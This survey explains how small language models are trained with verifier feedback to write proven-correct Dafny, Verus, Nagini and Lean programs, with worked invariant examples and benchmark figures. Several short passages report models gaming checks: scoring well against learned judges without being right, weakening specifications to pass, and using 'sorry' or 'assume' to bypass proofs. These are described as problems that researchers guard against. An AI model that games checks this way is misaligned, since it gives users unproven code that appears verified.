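# Training small language models to write and prove correct programs

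## What a program verifier checks and what the model writes

A program verifier is a tool that takes a program and a formal statement of what the program must do, and tries to prove that the program does it on every possible input. Testing, the usual way to check code, covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Verifiers have existed for decades, but most software never goes through one, mainly because a person has to do the work of writing the proof, or at least the difficult parts of it. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose machine-checked proof of correctness is more than three times as long as the compiler's own code.

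Language models can now do part of that writing. Much of the research uses small models. Here, "small" means that a model has up to about 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or has more but uses only a few billion of them to produce each token, or word fragment. Such models make mistakes even after training, but they can still write proofs that people rely on, because a separate tool checks every proof.

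### One program in three parts

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a short program called Find to show how a verified program divides into parts. Find is written in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. It looks for a number x in an array a and returns a position i. Comments mark postconditions with Q and loop invariants with I.

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
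  // specification
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length                        // Q1
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x                // Q2
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x      // Q3
{
  // implementation, from here down
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    // proof annotations
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length                    // I1
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x  // I2
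  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }   // found
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification, the formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Each is a postcondition, a claim that must hold when the method returns. A specification can also contain preconditions, which the caller must satisfy before calling the method, but Find needs none because it accepts any array and any number. Q1 requires i to be between 0 and the length of the array. Q2 requires that if i is a valid position in the array, then x is at that position. (The arrow means "implies", and an implication with a false left side counts as true.) Q3 requires that x not appear at any earlier position.

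For the array [4, 7, 7] and x = 7, the only answer that satisfies all three conditions is 1, the position of the first 7, counting from 0. For x = 5 it is 3, the length of the array, which signals that 5 is absent. If Q3 were left out, a one-line body that sets i to a.Length would meet the specification for every array without searching it.

The assignment, the loop and the test inside it are the implementation, which is the executable code. I1 and I2 are proof annotations. They have no effect when the program runs and are there only so that the verifier can connect the code with the specification. Other programs also need intermediate assertions, termination measures and calls to lemmas, which are auxiliary facts with their own proofs.

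Ma and colleagues build two tasks by removing different parts of such a program. In annotation repair, the model receives the specification and a working implementation without I1 and I2, and must supply the annotations. In verified code generation, it receives the method's first line and Q1 to Q3, and writes both the code and the annotations. In both tasks, the model must return the specification unchanged.

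### The loop rule, worked by hand

The reasoning inside these tools goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave rules for proving properties of programs from their text alone. His basic unit is now known as the Hoare triple, in modern notation

{P} C {Q}

which means: if P is true before the code C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. For Find, P is simply "true", since there are no preconditions, C is the body, and Q is the conjunction of Q1, Q2 and Q3.

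Assignments are easy. If a statement about i has to hold after i := i + 1, then the same statement with i + 1 written in place of i has to hold before it. Loops are harder, because nobody can tell from the text how many times the program will go round. Hoare's rule of iteration avoids counting. Let B be the loop's condition, S its body and I a statement that somebody proposes as the invariant:

if {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}

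So an argument about one arbitrary pass covers every pass. To use the rule, a verifier must prove that the invariant holds on entry to the loop, that each pass preserves it, and that on exit it implies the postcondition. In Find, the invariant is I1 and I2 together.

On entry, i is 0, so I1 becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ a.Length, which is true because no array has a negative length. I2 is a claim about every k with 0 ≤ k < 0, and it is true because no such k exists.

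To prove preservation, we assume that I1, I2 and the loop condition i < a.Length hold at the start of an arbitrary pass. I1 and the loop condition put i inside the array, so reading a[i] is safe, which Dafny also requires us to prove. In the first case, a[i] is not x and the program adds 1 to i, so I1 and I2 must hold with i + 1 in place of i. The new I1 is 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ a.Length, which follows from the old I1 and i < a.Length. The new I2 covers every k up to and including the old i. It holds for every k below i by the old I2, and for k = i because a[i] is not x.

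If a[i] is x, the method returns immediately, so the verifier doesn't need to check that the invariants still hold. But it must check the postconditions here, because they must hold at every return point, as Dafny's getting-started guide explains. Q1 follows from I1, Q2 holds because a[i] is x, and Q3 is the same statement as I2.

The remaining case is the ordinary exit, where the loop condition is false. Then i ≥ a.Length, which together with I1 implies i = a.Length. Q1 again follows from I1. Q2 holds because its left side is false. Q3 is the same as I2, and since i = a.Length, it means that x is nowhere in the array.

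Hoare noted that his rules describe the result only if the program finishes, so a loop that runs forever would satisfy any postcondition. Dafny therefore also requires a termination measure, a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink indefinitely. Here the measure is a.Length − i, which Dafny infers automatically for loops of this shape.

### Why the verifier rejects a correct program

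Deleting only I2 makes Dafny reject the program, even though the executable code is unchanged and still returns the right answer for every array.

The proof fails because the loop rule treats each pass as arbitrary. According to an answer on the Dafny website, the verifier gives the variables arbitrary values at the top of each iteration and then assumes only the loop invariant. Without I2, the only constraint on i is that it lies between 0 and a.Length. For example, the array [7, 7] with x = 7 and i = 1 satisfies I1 and the loop condition. Since a[1] is 7, the method returns 1, but Q3 then requires that a[0] is not 7, which is false. A real run never reaches this state, because it would have returned at position 0. I2 ruled the state out by stating that the loop had already passed over every earlier position without finding x. The proof also fails when the loop ends normally, since the array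 [7] with x = 7 and i = 1 satisfies I1, ends the loop and violates Q3.

Deleting I1 instead produces a different error: the verifier reports that I2 may read outside the array. I2 reads a[k] for every k below i, and without I1 nothing limits i to the array's length.

Acceptance means that a proof exists, but rejection can mean either that the code is wrong or only that the verifier lacked a fact it needed. Telling these apart can be difficult, according to the Dafny guide. If a model writes a correct search loop but omits I2, the verifier rejects the program just as it would reject nonsense.

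Viper's tutorial page *Loop Invariants* points out that no general procedure determines which invariants a program needs, so a better tool can't always supply them. Find is an easy case because I1 and I2 repeat Q1 and Q3 word for word. The Dafny guide has a harder example, a method that computes the n-th Fibonacci number b by keeping the previous one in a variable a. Its postcondition mentions only b, but the proof also needs an invariant about a that the proof's writer has to come up with.

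### Solvers and kernels

Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) are automatic verifiers. Each turns the program, its specification and its annotations into proof obligations, which are single logical claims like the ones worked through above. It then passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic logic engine such as Z3. The solver looks for values that satisfy the assumptions but make the conclusion false. If it can show that none exist, the obligation holds. If it finds some, or runs out of time, the verifier reports a failure. Nobody has to write or read the full proof, only the annotations the solver needs.

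In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, somebody writes a proof as a series of steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks the inferences. In an Isabelle example from First and Ringer, the theorem states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum of terms gives the same result as summing f of each term. The human proof takes more than a dozen lines, handling finite and infinite sets separately and using induction for the finite ones. Their model found a two-line proof that uses an induction rule covering both cases. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main tool for finding proofs automatically, fails on this theorem by default because the theorem needs induction.

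A model that works with Dafny writes hints and leaves the rest of the proof to the solver, while a model that works with Lean or Isabelle has to write the proof itself, using any automation the proof assistant has for the smaller steps.

### Why an untrusted author may write the proof

Yuriy Brun, a co-author of *Baldur*, says in Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* that language models tend to "fail silently", presenting wrong answers the same way as right ones. They can still be used to write proofs because program verifiers, which predate language models, can reject incorrect proofs.

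*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses how an operating system kernel can determine whether a program from an unknown source is safe to run. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the general scheme. The receiver publishes a safety policy, a formal description of what foreign code may do, and the sender attaches a proof that the code obeys it. Both sides compute the same logical formula from the code and its loop invariants, and if the formula is true, the code is safe. The sender proves the formula, and the receiver checks the proof with a short, simple program. Because the receiver computes the formula itself, the sender can't get code accepted by proving an easier claim. If anyone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The receiver has to trust its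 checker and the soundness of its policy, but not the sender.

A language model can take the sender's place without changing the argument. The guarantee is the same even if the model guessed the invariants or copied them from a similar program. The specification serves as the safety policy, so it must not come from the model under test. Two differences from Necula's setting weaken the analogy. Practical verifiers contain escape hatches, which are constructs that make the tool accept a claim without proof, such as "assume" in Dafny and "sorry" in Lean and Isabelle. First and Ringer had to make their checker discard any proof that contained "sorry" or the related "oops". An SMT solver is also a far bigger program than Necula's checker, which enlarges the trusted base, everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean.

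An alternative to a program verifier is a second model trained to judge whether code is correct. A learned judge needs no formal specification or annotations, and it can be applied to any program in any language. But Ma and colleagues observe that a learned reward model only approximates correctness, and that training against it pushes a model toward answers that score well without being right.

When most attempts are incorrect, a substantial share of the programs that even an accurate judge passes can be wrong. If 500 of 10,000 attempts are correct and the judge errs on 1% of both correct and incorrect attempts, it passes 495 correct programs and 95 incorrect ones, so about 16% of what it passes is wrong. A sound verifier might reject half of the correct attempts because their annotations are too weak, but the 250 programs it accepted would all meet the specification. The judge may well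 be more convenient for ranking drafts, but the verifier's 250 programs are more useful than the judge's 590 when someone has to rely on the results.

### From Baldur to training against the verifier

The two main ways to make a model better at writing proofs are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples, each a task with its answer, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce that answer when given that task. For Find, the task could be the program without I1 and I2, and the answer could be the same program with both restored. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can come from a verifier. The usual method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt's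 score with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

Baldur used the first way in 2023. First and Ringer fine-tuned the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Minerva, a language model already trained on mathematical text, on proofs from a collection of 183,000 Isabelle theorems. Earlier neural provers had predicted one proof step at a time and consulted the proof assistant after each. Baldur wrote each proof in one pass, with up to 64 attempts per theorem, and Isabelle checked the results. On 6,336 test theorems, the 62-billion-parameter version proved 47.9%, against 39.0% for an earlier language model with step-by-step search. Thor, a system that combines a language model with Sledgehammer, proved 57.0%, and together Thor and the 8-billion-parameter Baldur proved 65.7%.

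The 8-billion model on its own reached 47.5%, almost matching a model nearly eight times its size, although First and Ringer could not tune the larger model as thoroughly. The test was fairly favorable to the model. It drew its theorems at random from the same projects as the training data, so the training set could have included a theorem very similar to one in the test. The model also saw the lines before the theorem in its file. First and Ringer looked at five theorems that it could prove only with this context, and in three of them it had adapted a nearby proof.

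They also trained a second model to repair failed proofs. With the same amount of compute, it proved 1.5 percentage points more of the theorems than the plain generator, but only when it was given Isabelle's error messages. The repair model's training data therefore included those messages, but the proofs it learned to imitate were still written by people.

For the next two years, most systems used the verifier only at run time, to select which outputs to keep, and left the model's parameters unchanged. The survey by Ma and colleagues mentions Clover (2024), which used the verifier as an acceptance test; VerMCTS (2024), which used it to guide a search through partial programs; and AlphaVerus (2025), which used it to filter a model's output in a self-improvement loop.

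Reinforcement learning against a checker was first established in mathematics, where DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Kimina-Prover (both 2025) were trained with feedback from Lean. Smaller-scale work with program verifiers followed. Re:Form (2026) trained models on Dafny, and Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) applied verification feedback to small models. Ma and colleagues then trained a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, against a live verifier. On verified code generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the model's success rate on programs held out of training rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The 93.5% is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the best version of the model by its score on those same held-out tasks.

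## Choosing a language, a verifier and a task to train on

Before training, someone has to choose which language the model will write and which parts of a verified program it must supply. These choices determine how often the untrained model succeeds, and a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. They also determine what the proof covers. For example, a proof about a Dafny program doesn't apply to a Python program that someone later writes by hand to do the same job.

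### Six verifiers compared

Besides Dafny, Verus, Nagini and Lean, the comparison includes F* and SPARK. F* (pronounced "F star") is a functional language. Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that it combines an SMT solver with tactics, the commands that carry out proof steps in a proof assistant. SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language common in aircraft and rail systems, and it also relies on SMT solvers.

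| Verifier | Code that ships | Proof work left to the model | Report when a proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python from Dafny's compiler | Invariants, assertions, some lemmas | Each failed obligation, its kind and its line |
| Verus | The Rust source; the compiler drops specification and proof | As in Dafny, plus bounds on machine integers | Each failed obligation and its line, mixed with Rust compiler errors |
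| Nagini | The Python source, with type annotations | As in Dafny, plus permissions to read and write objects | Each failed obligation, its kind and its line |
| F* | OCaml or C generated from the F* source | Lemmas and precise types, with tactics where the solver fails | The failed obligation, or the open goals inside a tactic proof |
| SPARK | The Ada source | Invariants and assertions | Each unproved check and its line, sometimes with example values that break it |
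| Lean | Compiled Lean, or Rust by way of Aeneas | The whole proof, with tactics for the smaller steps | The goals still open and the facts available for each |

Proofs are harder to write in Verus than in Dafny, although the two look alike in the table. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so adding two of them can't overflow. Verus uses Rust's fixed-width integers, so the model must also prove that the sum fits into, say, 32 bits.

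Ma and colleagues trained on SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks built from resolved issues in 12 Python projects. Each task contains a Nagini program that models the behavior the fix requires, but the patch to the project itself is separate code that only tests check.

An error report helps only if the errors concern the proof. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini-3 Flash 15 rounds to repair its programs and classified its errors. In Dafny, the model fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, those errors persisted through all 15 rounds, probably because a Verus program has to follow both Rust's syntax and Verus's own rules. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas, and it also misapplied real ones.

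Training data is scarce for all of these tools, though not equally. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports 782 programs in DafnyBench, against 150 and 223 in two Verus collections, the second of which also covers other languages. Lean has a set of nearly 99,000 theorems, but they are about mathematics. Its collections of programming tasks include three with between 113 and 189 tasks each, and FVAPPS, which has 4,715 tasks but weaker specifications that allow more trivial solutions. Nagini has the 500 SWE-Proof tasks, but only 257 of their reference proofs have any annotations. Tan mentions that F*, despite its small following, has a corpus of 940,000 lines from projects whose code runs in Windows, Linux, Python and Firefox. Researchers have used this corpus to supply small open models with similar proofs as examples. Anyone who picks SPARK will probably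 have to collect programs from Ada projects first.

A shortage of training data needn't rule out a language, because some skill transfers from other languages. Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model only on Dafny, then tested it on a Verus version of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. Its success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6% on code generation and from 9.5% to 13.1% on annotation repair, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

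Ma and colleagues stopped a Dafny check after 30 seconds and a Nagini check after 90. Nagini took about three times as long as Dafny, partly because it has to start a Java virtual machine and translate the program into Viper's language. Keeping the Nagini processes running between checks cut the wait roughly tenfold. On DafnyBench, one training step of the 35-billion-parameter model took about an hour, most of it spent updating the parameters and generating attempts. The checks ran while the model was still writing other attempts, and a shorter time limit did not shorten the step. For the other four tools, it is worth timing a few hundred known-good programs before planning a run.

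### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

Lean's small kernel leaves less to trust than Dafny's SMT solver. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason not to train on Dafny alone. Most production software isn't written in Lean, but Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean, so a team can ship the Rust and prove theorems about the translation.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes the two stages of the translation. First, a companion tool called Charon converts the Rust compiler's intermediate code into a simpler language called LLBC. Aeneas then turns the LLBC into Lean functions that use only values, with no pointers or memory. In the small example below, the Rust function adds 1 to a number in place, and the Lean function is a simplified translation of it.

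```
fn bump(x: &mut u32) { *x = *x + 1; }

def bump (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1#u32
```

The Rust version changes x through a mutable reference and returns nothing, while the Lean version takes the old value and returns the new one. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), this is sound because Rust's ownership rules prevent anything else from accessing the value while the reference exists. Without those rules, another part of the program could change x while the function is running, and the Lean version would not reflect the change.

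The word "Result" is there because the addition can fail. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) lists the three possible outcomes: "ok" with a value, "fail" where the Rust program would stop with an error, and "div" where it would run forever. If x is 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, bump returns "fail". A theorem about bump would state that for every smaller x, the outcome is "ok" with the value x + 1.

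Loops become recursive functions, and what a Dafny programmer would write as a loop invariant typically becomes the statement to prove by induction. All of this happens in Lean files, and the Rust source needs no annotations.

Proofs about programs translated by Aeneas are still long. In the seven translated programs that *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) examines, the proofs had to deal explicitly with overflow, array bounds, termination and changing state, and one of the seven programs remained unproved. The method covers only safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces the ownership rules. The translator also becomes part of the trusted base, which is a real drawback. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* notes that an independent analysis of Hax, a similar tool, found mismatches between its output and Rust's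 behavior. The job is harder still for Python, which lacks the type and ownership information that Aeneas relies on, as *PastaLean* (2026) points out.

### Three tasks

Annotation repair trains a model only to find the facts that connect code with its specification. It suits existing software, but people still have to write the specification. If the code is wrong, no annotation will make the proof succeed.

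In verified code generation, a model learns to write both a program and its proof, so a person no longer has to write the code. The specification is then the only statement of what the program should do, and its author has to include every requirement that matters.

In the most ambitious task, the model is given a description in ordinary language and writes the specification, code and proof. A person then has to judge whether the specification matches the description, because the verifier can't. Tan reports that on VERINA, the Lean collection with 189 tasks, 72.6% of the code and 52.3% of the specifications written by OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, were correct, but it completed only 4.9% of the proofs. A model in training can easily raise its proof rate by writing specifications that require less of the code.

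This order ranks the tasks by how much the model has to write, which doesn't always match how often it succeeds. On DafnyBench, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model of Ma and colleagues passed verification on 26.6% of annotation repairs and 43.4% of code generation tasks. On SWE-Proof, the untrained 35-billion-parameter model passed on 3.1% of repairs and 56.3% of code generation tasks. This is probably partly because a model writing its own code can choose code that it can prove, whereas in repair it has to prove somebody else's. The test sets also differ, because Ma and colleagues removed programs that need no annotations (243 of the 500 in SWE-Proof) from the repair set but kept them in the code generation set.

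### The Vericoding Benchmark

The largest comparison across languages is the Vericoding Benchmark, which Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025. It tests verified code generation with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some come from earlier collections of verified programs, including DafnyBench and VERINA. Others are based on ordinary programming exercises, such as those in HumanEval, or on the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Bursuc and colleagues also wrote 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. They removed any existing code and proofs, and used language models to translate specifications from one language into the others. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

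They then ran nine general-purpose models without further training. Each model received a specification and returned code with a proof. A script searched the answer for constructs that bypass verification, and the verifier checked it. If the answer failed either check, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to four times, or nine times on the large-number tasks.

The nine models solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model was Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny (67.5%) and GPT-5 in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%). The Lean figures leave out the 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS, which Bursuc and colleagues scored separately.

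These numbers are now out of date, and they were already changing quickly at the time. On DafnyBench annotation repair, Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for the best single model, up from a record of 68% in June 2024. The ranking of the languages may last longer, if its causes persist.

The most obvious cause is that Dafny's solver automates work that a model writing Lean has to do itself. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the solved tasks and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. A group of 603 Lean tasks also depended on a new feature for reasoning about programs, and the models together solved only 7.6% of them, against 77.9% of the Dafny versions. Without that group, the share of Lean tasks solved would be about 33%.

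Zhao and colleagues removed much of this unfairness by writing the same 77 specifications of textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, so unequal tasks don't explain the gap. But GPT-5.3 Codex solved 11.7% in both Verus and Lean, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, with ten tries per task, did better in Lean (14.3%) than in Verus (10.4%). Automation can't be the only factor, since Verus has an SMT solver and Lean's proofs are mostly manual.

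Automation probably accounts for most of Dafny's lead over Lean. Verus seems to lose much of the same advantage because of machine integers, Rust's strict syntax and the small number of examples in models' training data. Training can help with the syntax and the shortage of examples. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models' training in Lean has been mainly on mathematics, which more training on programs could also change.

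### Why starting difficulty matters

Ma and colleagues trained models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on annotation repair in both Dafny and Nagini. In Dafny, the four models started with verification rates between 10.5% and 38.7%, and their best versions reached between 22.6% and 53.2%. In Nagini, the smallest model never verified a held-out task. The other three peaked between 1.7% and 3.4%, which is one or two tasks out of 58, and all three ended at 0%. They extended the 14-billion-parameter run to 120 steps, but it didn't recover.

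The Nagini tasks were too hard for these models. The median SWE-Proof specification is 117 lines long, compared with 16 in DafnyBench, and the proofs involve several functions. GRPO trains on differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so a task provides no training signal when all attempts fail equally.

Training can succeed even when a model starts with a low success rate. The 35-billion-parameter model started at 3.1% on the same Nagini tasks and reached 68.8%. According to Ma and colleagues, nearly all of its early training signal came from credit for partly finished proofs. Judged only by its early rate of complete proofs, this run would also have looked hopeless.

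The language and the size of the task both affect the difficulty. On annotation repair for versions of HumanEval, the untrained 35-billion-parameter model verified 54.5% in Dafny, 23.1% in Nagini and 9.5% in Verus. In Nagini, it succeeded far more often on these single functions than on the SWE-Proof tasks. Before a long run, it is sensible to sample several attempts on about fifty tasks and count how many prove everything they should and how many prove at least part of it. If both counts are near zero, easier tasks or a larger model will help more than a longer run.

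| Purpose | Language and tool | Task to train on | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run with a model well under 35 billion parameters | Dafny | Annotation repair on single functions | Starting rate on held-out tasks |
| New component, free choice of language | Dafny | Verified code generation | Dafny's compiler produces the code that ships |
| Existing Rust code, mostly automatic proofs | Verus | Annotation repair, after practice on Verus syntax | Few examples; persistent syntax errors |
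| Rust code whose proofs should rest on a small kernel | Aeneas and Lean | Proofs of fixed theorems about the translated code | Long proofs; safe Rust only |
| Existing Python code | Nagini | Single functions first, whole-project tasks with about 35 billion parameters | Whether the proof covers the real code or a model of it |
| Existing F* project | F* | Proof repair, with similar proofs from the project as examples | Dependence on that project's lemmas |
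| Existing Ada code | SPARK | Annotation repair | Collecting training programs |
| Drafting specifications from plain descriptions | Dafny or Lean | Specification, code and proof together | A person must review every specification |

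## Making training data and fine-tuning on verified programs

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples to imitate, and few verified programs exist. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found fewer than 500 Rust files on GitHub that Verus had verified. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that by early 2026 there were eight open-source verified systems with under 200,000 lines of code in total, which is still too little to train a model on.

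Ordinary Rust code is plentiful, but much of it uses features that Verus doesn't fully support, such as iterators and hash maps, and almost none of it has a formal specification. Proofs are also slow to write. Chen and colleagues point out that experts needed many months to write a couple of thousand lines of Verus proof.

Researchers therefore have language models write the examples. Because a verifier filters the results, even a model that usually fails can contribute a few good ones. But the verifier also accepts programs with pointless specifications and duplicates of programs it has already accepted. Much of the work in the projects below goes into keeping both out of the training data.

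### From contest problems to Dafny programs

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche et al., 2025) starts from about 12,800 programming-contest problems, each with a description, a Python solution and test cases. For each problem, a language model writes the first line of a Dafny method, then a specification and tests. Dafny checks the syntax, and a second model suggests corrections based on the errors.

The pipeline then freezes the specification, and a model writes the code and the annotations. The final program must keep the original preconditions exactly and include all the original postconditions, though it may add more. It must also verify and pass the tests. Without the freeze, a model could remove an error by weakening the postcondition that caused it. Bakšys and colleagues saw repeated corrections weaken specifications this way in the first stage.

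One of the resulting programs checks whether a string is a palindrome. Here is a shortened version, in which |s| is the length of the string.

```
method IsPalindrome(s: string) returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok <==> forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| / 2 ==> s[k] == s[|s| - 1 - k]
{
  ok := true;
  var n := 0;
  while n < |s| / 2
    invariant 0 <= n <= |s| / 2
    invariant ok <==> forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> s[k] == s[|s| - 1 - k]
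  {
    if s[n] != s[|s| - 1 - n] { ok := false; return; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny can help check the specification before any code exists. In one test case, s is "aba" and the right answer for ok is true. The pipeline substitutes these values into the postcondition, and Dafny should be able to prove it. The pipeline then changes ok to false, and the proof should fail. Suppose the postcondition said only that ok is true for strings of at most one character. Because "aba" has three characters, the postcondition would hold with either answer. Dafny would then prove it with the wrong answer too, which shows that the specification is too weak.

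ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs, about one for every five problems. It succeeded on easy problems more than twice as often as on the hardest ones, so the collection leans toward simple programs.

### One program, several training examples

Bakšys and colleagues trained on the finished programs as well as the specifications and failed drafts from each run, which gave them six kinds of exercise. The table shows what each kind could look like for the palindrome program. The two faulty drafts are invented, since real ones depend on what went wrong in a given run.

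| Exercise | What the model receives | What it must write | Examples in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program from description | "Check whether a string is a palindrome" | The whole program | 2,751 |
| Specification from description | The same sentence | The first line and the postcondition | 5,225 |
| Code from specification | The first line and the postcondition | The body, with both invariants | 2,751 |
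| Annotation repair | The program without its two invariants | The two invariants | 1,743 |
| Specification repair | A postcondition that covers only strings of at most one character, with feedback | The full postcondition | 2,353 |
| Implementation repair | A body without the second invariant, with Dafny's error | The corrected body | 4,562 |

The total is 19,385 examples, or about seven per program. Only 1,743 programs produced an annotation exercise, because the other thousand or so verify without any annotations. Splitting programs this way teaches more skills but doesn't add new algorithms. All the palindrome exercises, for example, use the same loop and idea.

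Bakšys and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 Coder, a general coding model with 7 billion parameters. The share of DafnyBench annotation repair tasks that it solved within ten attempts rose from 32.4% to 56.9%. (An earlier abstract of *ATLAS* gives this gain as 23 points.) On DafnySynthesis, a set of short programming tasks described in ordinary language, the share solved within five attempts rose from 15.8% to 65.8%.

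The DafnyBench gain is larger than it looks. Dafny verifies 26.9% of the programs even with their annotations removed, so a model can pass those by returning them unchanged. If the model passed all of them both before and after training, its success rate on the remaining programs rose from about 8% to 41%.

The DafnySynthesis gain is harder to interpret because the model writes its own specification, and a program counts as solved if it verifies and its specification isn't trivial. Some of the 65.8% may be programs that verify but don't do quite what the description asked. Checking specifications when making the training data seems to have helped, since the score was only 58.4% when Bakšys and colleagues left out the checks. On DafnyBench, which supplies the specifications, leaving out the checks made almost no difference.

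The fine-tuned model solved 55.8% of the DafnyBench tasks on its first attempt and only 1.1 points more after ten attempts. Claude 3 Opus, an older commercial model, went from 53.8% to 67.8%. Bakšys and colleagues suspect that their model gained so little because it is small. Fine-tuning probably wasn't the cause, because the model gained just as little from ten attempts before fine-tuning.

### Inventing the problems too

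ATLAS needs a new contest problem for every new program. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that avoids this limit by having a model invent the problems.

VeruSyn begins by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 10,000 verified programs and 15,000 repair examples from SAFE, an earlier project by Chen and colleagues. Each training prompt consists of instructions followed by a Rust program, and the answer is the same program with annotations. To get new programs, VeruSyn gives the trained model only the instructions. The model continues the prompt with a new Rust program and its specification, then writes the annotated version.

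On its own, this tends to repeat the few Verus features that SAFE's programs use, mainly loop invariants and nonlinear arithmetic. So Verus experts wrote close to 1,000 seed programs, each showing one feature from the Verus tutorial. The model wrote thousands of variants of each and tried to repair the programs that failed. VeruSyn then fine-tuned Llama again on everything that had passed and repeated the process with the better model.

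The two rounds produced 43.2 million programs. Removing duplicates left 14.7 million, and Verus accepted 7.7 million of those, including repaired ones. The final dataset has 6.9 million, because some programs no longer verified under a newer release of Verus. *FORMAL DISCO* (Poesia, Henniger and Hsu, 2026) has since released large synthetic datasets for Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verifier for C.

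Most of these programs are far simpler than real systems code. The tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench, a test set from real Rust systems, average 947 lines, compared with 39 for SAFE's programs. VeruSyn therefore adds 4,557 examples from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as a coding agent. The agent wrote proofs for a sample of the synthetic programs and for 289 tasks from three real systems. VeruSyn kept the logs of successful runs, including the agent's reasoning, its failed drafts and the errors Verus reported.

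The model trained on all this was Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. On 560 tasks from the other systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, with 100 attempts per task, it solved 39%, up from 10% before training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%. At listed token prices, the attempts cost $0.17 per task with the small model and $8.04 with Claude. With five rounds of repair, the small model solved 49% for $0.61 per task. This beat Claude without repair at about a thirteenth of the price, but Claude with repair solved 54% for $39.24 per task.

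These savings depend on making many attempts and using Verus to find one that works. On a single attempt, the small model solved only 7% of the tasks, against 26% for Claude. The prices cover only the tokens used in the test, not the cost of making the data or of the training, which took about 50 hours on 32 H200 GPUs.

Most of the improvement on real systems came from the 4,557 agent examples. A model trained only on them solved 35% of the tasks, while a model trained only on the 6.9 million synthetic programs solved 15%. Adding as little as 0.5% of the synthetic programs to the agent examples worked about as well as adding all of them. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the teacher. With logs from o4-mini, a weaker commercial model, the trained model solved 15% of the tasks instead of 39%.

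The pattern reversed on VerusBench, a set of 150 small algorithmic programs. Training on the synthetic programs alone gave a 57% success rate on the first attempt, and adding the agent examples cut it to 18%. With 100 attempts, the gap narrowed to 79% against 75%. Someone training a model for small functions may do better without the agent examples, at least if the model gets only one attempt.

### Loops that retrain on what passes

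SAFE, the source of VeruSyn's first examples, started with no verified programs of its own. Chen and colleagues collected 45,395 small functions from coding exercises, and GPT-4o, a commercial model, successfully rewrote 21,398 of them for Verus. GPT-4o then wrote the first specifications. In two further rounds, a model fine-tuned on the better specifications wrote more, bringing the total to 19,017.

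Proofs were the hardest part. GPT-4o produced proofs for somewhat more than a thousand functions in a month. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, a 33-billion-parameter model, on those proofs and had it try to write proofs for all the functions. Verus checked the proofs, and the correct ones became training data for the next version of the model. After three rounds, they had 9,706 verified programs.

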